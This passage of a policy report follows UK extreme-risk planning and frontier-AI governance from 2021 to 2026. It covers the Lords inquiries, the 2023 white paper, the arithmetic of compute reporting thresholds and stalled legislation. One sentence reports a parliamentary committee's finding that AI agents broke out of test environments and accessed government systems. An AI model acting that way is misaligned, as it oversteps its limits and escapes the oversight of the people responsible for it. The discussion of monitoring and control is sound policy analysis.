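Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung contributed the AI chapter, and Hilton contributed the one on risk management. Belfield was the only named contributor to the chapter on research funding, so free computing is the AI proposal in the 2021 submission most clearly linked to him. It also accounted for more than four-fifths of the costs in the table.

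His chapter explained that many advances in machine learning needed more computing than universities and charities could afford, and that research had therefore shifted towards short-term aims. A public pool would give free or subsidised computing to people working on AI safety, medicine or clean energy, and to those who audit commercial systems. It would also support open-source alternatives to commercial models. This conflicts somewhat with the other uses, because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards.

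The government announced a public AI Research Resource in 2023 and later raised its budget to £300 million. The resource resembles the proposal, but Ord and colleagues had noted that the United States was already investigating the idea, so British officials had another obvious model.

### The Lords inquiry and the government's reply

Belfield had no part in CSER's evidence to the Lords committee on risk planning. The reference lists in the Cabinet Office submission and in *Future Proof* give its authors as Avin, Sundaram, Whittlestone, Maas and Hobson, all of whom except Avin wrote the Cabinet Office submission with Belfield. *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee* was more general than the Cabinet Office submission, covering how to define extreme risks and which methods of foresight and governance suit them.

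After hearing 85 witnesses, the peers published the House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. They found that the government's risk assessment had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks", which was close to the Cambridge group's complaint. They recommended a five-year horizon for most risks and an additional 15-year assessment for unlikely, chronic and very serious ones. They also wanted officials to assess both how likely each risk was and how vulnerable the country was to it.

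The committee also called for a Government Chief Risk Officer, as *Future Proof* had six months earlier. Rees and Browne, the two committee members with links to CSER, had both endorsed *Future Proof* in its opening pages. They may have persuaded their colleagues, but chief risk officers are common in large companies, so the committee could have got the idea elsewhere.

In the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), ministers accepted many of the 30 recommendations, put off a decision on the Chief Risk Officer, and agreed to assess some risks over as long as five years. They kept a two-year period for many malicious risks, such as terrorism, because longer forecasts were too uncertain. The deliberate misuse of AI would probably fall into that group. Uncertainty is a good reason not to publish a precise forecast for 2035, but it does not justify leaving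 that period out of the assessment, since the peers had asked for longer assessments of such risks because their timing is hard to predict.

The government firmly rejected only two proposals: paying volunteers for missed work, and legally requiring infrastructure operators to publish an audited plan for keeping their services running. Ministers said that departments already worked closely with operators and that published plans could help an attacker. The second reason is sound, but a regulator could audit the plans in private. Ministers who would not require even a continuity plan were unlikely to legislate for AI standards in the same companies, and they did not mention AI in their reply.

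Peers did not debate the report until January 2023. The opening speaker in the House of Lords (2023) recalled the official estimate of up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus pandemic and said about 211,000 people had since died.

### Resilience policy since 2022

In a written answer to Parliament in 2022, ministers said the strategy would draw on the call for evidence and on reports from parliamentary committees. The government published it that December as the UK Government Resilience Framework. The framework created a Head of Resilience, a more modest post than the Chief Risk Officer peers had wanted. It also promised resilience standards for the private sector and left open the possibility of regulating the most important industries.

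AI entered the National Risk Register in 2023 as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government uses the term for long-term problems that wear down society or the economy. This was an advance on a register that looked only two years ahead, but officials gave chronic risks no score for likelihood or impact and no worst-case scenario, so readers could not compare an AI catastrophe with a flood or a pandemic. The UK Government (2026) said in its progress report on the 2025 Resilience Action Plan that it had since published a refreshed register.

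The Lords returned to the subject in January 2026 with a new National Resilience Committee. According to the Hazards Forum (2026), it had until 30 November to report, and it finished two weeks early. In its report, *Are we ready?* (House of Lords, 2026), the committee called the government complacent and the country underprepared. It quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, as saying that AI was "supercharging" risks from cyber-attacks to biological weapons. Its other main worry was that several emergencies could happen at once and make each other worse, a concern Maas and colleagues had also raised in 2021.

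UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists new versions of two of the earlier proposals: a Chief Resilience Officer at the highest civil service rank, and statutory duties for businesses essential to national resilience. Neither is specifically about AI. Ministers should reply in January 2027, under the usual two-month convention.

The nearest thing to a statutory standard is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament when the peers reported. Martin (2026) wrote in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the bill had been in development for more than five years and that the committee thought it fell short of the security standards the country needed. Even a stronger bill would cover only part of what the 2021 authors asked for, because a badly trained AI controller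 can cut off a city's power without anyone attacking it.

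## The 2023 AI white paper and the oversight of frontier AI

On 29 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the UK government published a white paper (a formal statement of policy plans) on regulating AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) invited comments until 21 June. Ministers had detailed plans for everyday uses of AI, but they mostly planned to watch and wait on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

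### Five principles and no new regulator

DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out five principles: AI systems should be safe and secure; organisations should be suitably open about when they use AI and how it works; the systems should treat people fairly; somebody should be accountable for them; and people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. Existing regulators would apply the principles, each in its own field. Ministers planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. They expected to give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles later, but would drop the idea if the voluntary approach worked.

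This approach regulates the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. DSIT gave the example of a fictional recruitment firm whose software shortlists job applicants. The regulators for equality, data protection and employment agencies would issue joint guidance on checking the software for bias and on how applicants could complain. The approach works well for software with a single purpose but badly for a large language model, which might shortlist applicants, write malware and advise patients. Officials admitted that such models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, but thought it "premature" to take specific action.

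The 2023 AI white paper proposed a central risk function, a team in government that would keep a register of AI risks across the economy and look for those that no regulator covered. Its work would include "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". Less than two years earlier, the Cabinet Office had doubted whether planning for such risks was practicable. The team could suggest remedies, such as widening a regulator's remit, but it would have no power over developers.

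The white paper's most concrete idea for frontier AI, in a case study on language models, was to monitor the compute used in training, perhaps with "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". In the consultation, officials asked whether measuring compute was a potential tool for governing these models. They also recognised that compute records would no longer show who had access to powerful models if more developers released theirs openly, because people could use such a model without training one.

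### Belfield's response and his colleagues' comments

The white paper's footnotes on possible harms cite *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a study of how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might exploit AI. Belfield was one of its 26 authors, along with Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and SJ Beard. According to CSER, officials also cited the paper by Whittlestone and Clark behind the 2021 call for state monitoring of AI. The second citation is more interesting because ministers were now proposing some monitoring themselves.

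CSER published comments on the white paper from several colleagues at the two Cambridge centres. Ó hÉigeartaigh was pleased that the government was considering compute monitoring and reporting requirements for the largest models, and welcomed the central risk function. Harry Law, a student fellow at LCFI, warned that existing regulators would need more money and technical skill. Eleanor Drage, a research fellow there, wanted companies to state their products' limitations as well as their capabilities.

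Belfield is not among the people quoted. CSER recorded only that he "separately co-authored a response" with Labour for the Long Term, a group that wants the Labour Party to plan for future generations. No public copy of this response has been found, so its recommendations are unknown. CSER's wording also leaves unclear whether he and his co-authors sent it to DSIT or only published it. Ó hÉigeartaigh was speaking for himself when he supported compute monitoring, so his view does not show what the response recommended.

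The nearest surviving document is *Submissions to the 2023 National Policy Forum*, which Labour for the Long Term sent to the Labour Party's policy forum in March 2023. The group asked for a "compute fund" much like the pool of free computing in the *Future Proof* chapter to which Belfield contributed. It also suggested compulsory impact assessments and more resources for the Equality and Human Rights Commission. But the document is a poor guide to what Belfield told the government about the white paper, because the group named no authors for its AI proposals, included nothing about compute thresholds, and was advising a party on what to do in office.

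CSER's account mentions no formal consultation response from CSER or LCFI as institutions. DSIT later published a list of respondents, but it shows only which organisations took part, not what they recommended.

### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Belfield's reasoning about compute is easier to find in his academic work. He was one of three corresponding authors on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024). The paper sets out options without prescribing any, and states that none of its 19 authors necessarily agrees with every claim. It therefore shows which arguments Belfield thought worth publishing, but not what he recommended to DSIT a year earlier.

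A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to make a model. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy almost for free and send across a border unnoticed. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. A government can keep chips from a particular buyer, as the United States has done with exports to China, but it cannot take back a published algorithm. An inspector can also calculate the amount of compute used from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

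Sastry and colleagues added that a very small number of companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the production of the machines that print the finest circuits. A rule that binds those companies therefore affects nearly every chip buyer.

The authors described a wide range of uses for this control. At the mild end, developers and cloud providers would report large training runs. A stronger measure would be an international registry of AI chips, and one of the strongest would require several parties to consent before a risky training run could go ahead. The authors differed widely on which measures, if any, were desirable. DSIT had suggested one of the mildest in 2023.

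### A training run measured against a threshold

Under a reporting threshold, a developer would estimate how much compute a planned training run will need. If the estimate were above the threshold, the developer would notify the regulator, ideally before training starts, and might have to describe its security and hand over test results later. Cloud providers would also report how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, which they know even when they don't know what the customer is computing. The regulator could compare the two reports and question a developer whose figure looked too low. A licensing system could use the same threshold, but the developer would need the regulator's permission to begin training.

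For an ordinary language model, a standard approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text in its training data. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it, which gives the six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need:

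6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The regulator can check this against the hardware. Suppose the developer rents 16,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Together they do 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish the run in about 65 days. If the cloud provider's records show that the chips ran for 180 days, the developer has used nearly 10²⁶ operations and needs to explain the discrepancy.

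The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, so this developer would have to notify the European Commission. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, so the developer would not have had to report under it. DSIT's white paper did not suggest a threshold. The choice of threshold matters because it determines which companies the law covers, and no scientific fact establishes the right one.

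Sastry and colleagues acknowledged several limits to compute controls. A specialised model can be dangerous with little compute, so one for designing pathogens might fall far below any practical threshold. Developers have reasons to evade the rules, and could split a training run between cloud providers so that none saw the total. Reports could leak commercial secrets, and strong controls could concentrate power in whoever runs them. Sastry and colleagues therefore wanted governments to exempt small-scale computing, protect privacy, review the controls regularly, and use them only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

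### Remote risks and present harms

Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say in how organisations use data, warned DSIT in its consultation response against an "overfocus on remote and extreme risks" that neglects near-term harms and benefits. It also thought the white paper gave regulators too little money and legal power.

This worry was hardly fair to the white paper itself, which was mostly about present uses such as recruitment and mentioned existential risk only briefly. A reporting threshold would also apply to only a handful of companies and would take no powers away from the regulators who deal with discrimination or unsafe products. The objection is stronger on funding. In early 2024 ministers announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills, but they had already given an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.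 Law had made a similar point about regulators' resources from inside LCFI, so people worried about extreme risks could easily agree with this part of the criticism.

The two kinds of harm have also become harder to separate since 2023. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. An official investigating those incidents would need much the same information from developers as one worried about a future catastrophe.

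### What happens when training gets cheaper

A compute threshold uses compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, but the relationship between the two keeps changing. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a fifth each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 4 × 10²⁴ in two years, below even the EU's threshold.

Sastry and colleagues listed algorithmic progress among the limits of their approach. One example they gave was the transformer, a 2017 neural network design that let developers get much more capable models from the same compute and data. If a similar advance let a developer train a leading model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a law with the American threshold would not cover it, but one with the EU's lower threshold would.

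Using compute only as a first filter is a better answer to the efficiency problem than repeatedly lowering the threshold. Each reduction would bring in more developers, eventually including universities and small companies that the authors wanted to leave alone. With compute as a first filter, the regulator would learn about large training runs early and then test the finished models to decide which ones needed stricter rules.

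Tests cannot completely replace the filter, because nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer has to budget for compute in advance. Labour's plans in opposition had this problem. According to the Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology*, Peter Kyle, then shadow science secretary, wanted companies to report when they intended to train models "beyond certain capabilities". Companies would have had to predict what their models could do, so officials would probably have needed a measure such as compute or spending to decide who had to report.

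### The government's reply and the AI Safety Institute

The government replied to the consultation in February 2024 with DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). Ministers kept the five principles voluntary and asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. They went further on frontier AI than in 2023, making a case for future "targeted binding requirements" on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems. They wrote that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but they set no date and promised to legislate only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

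Ministers argued, in a passage quoted by Time, that binding measures introduced "too soon" could fail to address the risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. This is a reasonable argument against licensing, which could stop a useful model because officials had misjudged it. It is a much weaker argument against reporting requirements, because ministers said they needed to understand the risks better and reports from developers would have helped. People in the technology industry were impatient too. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* reported that some of them warned the country could end up "powerless" without urgent legislation.

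In the meantime ministers relied on the AI Safety Institute, which they had set up in 2023 to test advanced models and do safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, leading developers had agreed to share their most powerful models with governments for testing. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

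The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work invaluable but stressed that it is not a regulator. The institute can give ministers very good information about the models it sees, but because companies cooperate voluntarily, it has no guarantee of seeing every important model before release or hearing about incidents. If its experts think a model is unsafe and the company disagrees, the company does not have to act.

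### Frontier AI legislation in late 2026

Labour had promised more than the Conservatives. After the white paper came out, it called in The Independent for proper oversight of the most powerful models, with measures that could range "from licensing to audits". Its 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing these models. The new government repeated the aim in that July's King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, but Bird & Bird noted in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that the speech included no AI bill. By December 2025 the Institute for the Future of Work, a research group, was describing a standalone bill as "postponed indefinitely" in its *AI Growth Lab Consultation*.

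Andy Burnham's government has not settled the matter. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Later in October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That could give the AI Security Institute's work some legal force. But ministers can only inspect models they know about, so reports on large training runs would still be useful.

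In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to see models or to restrict or halt their deployment, independent checks on safety claims, and compulsory incident reports. The MPs also wanted controls on how companies use models internally before release. None of the ten gaps is about compute as such, but a law that filled them would have to define which developers it covered, and compute is one of the few measures available before a model is finished.

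Ministers have put an international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, and hope to agree common safeguards during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). On 7 December, Constantin reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had told the BBC that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models (*Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

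Reynolds has a point about Britain's limited leverage. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and they could afford to leave a market as fairly small as the UK for a while. A British threshold would also do little about a Chinese model that anyone can download. But the EU already requires developers to notify it of large models, and they still sell there, although some have delayed products. Reynolds's argument is also much stronger against licensing than against reporting. A company might well keep a model out of Britain if it had to wait months for permission to train or release it, but it would have little reason to do so just to avoid reporting what it already reports to the EU.
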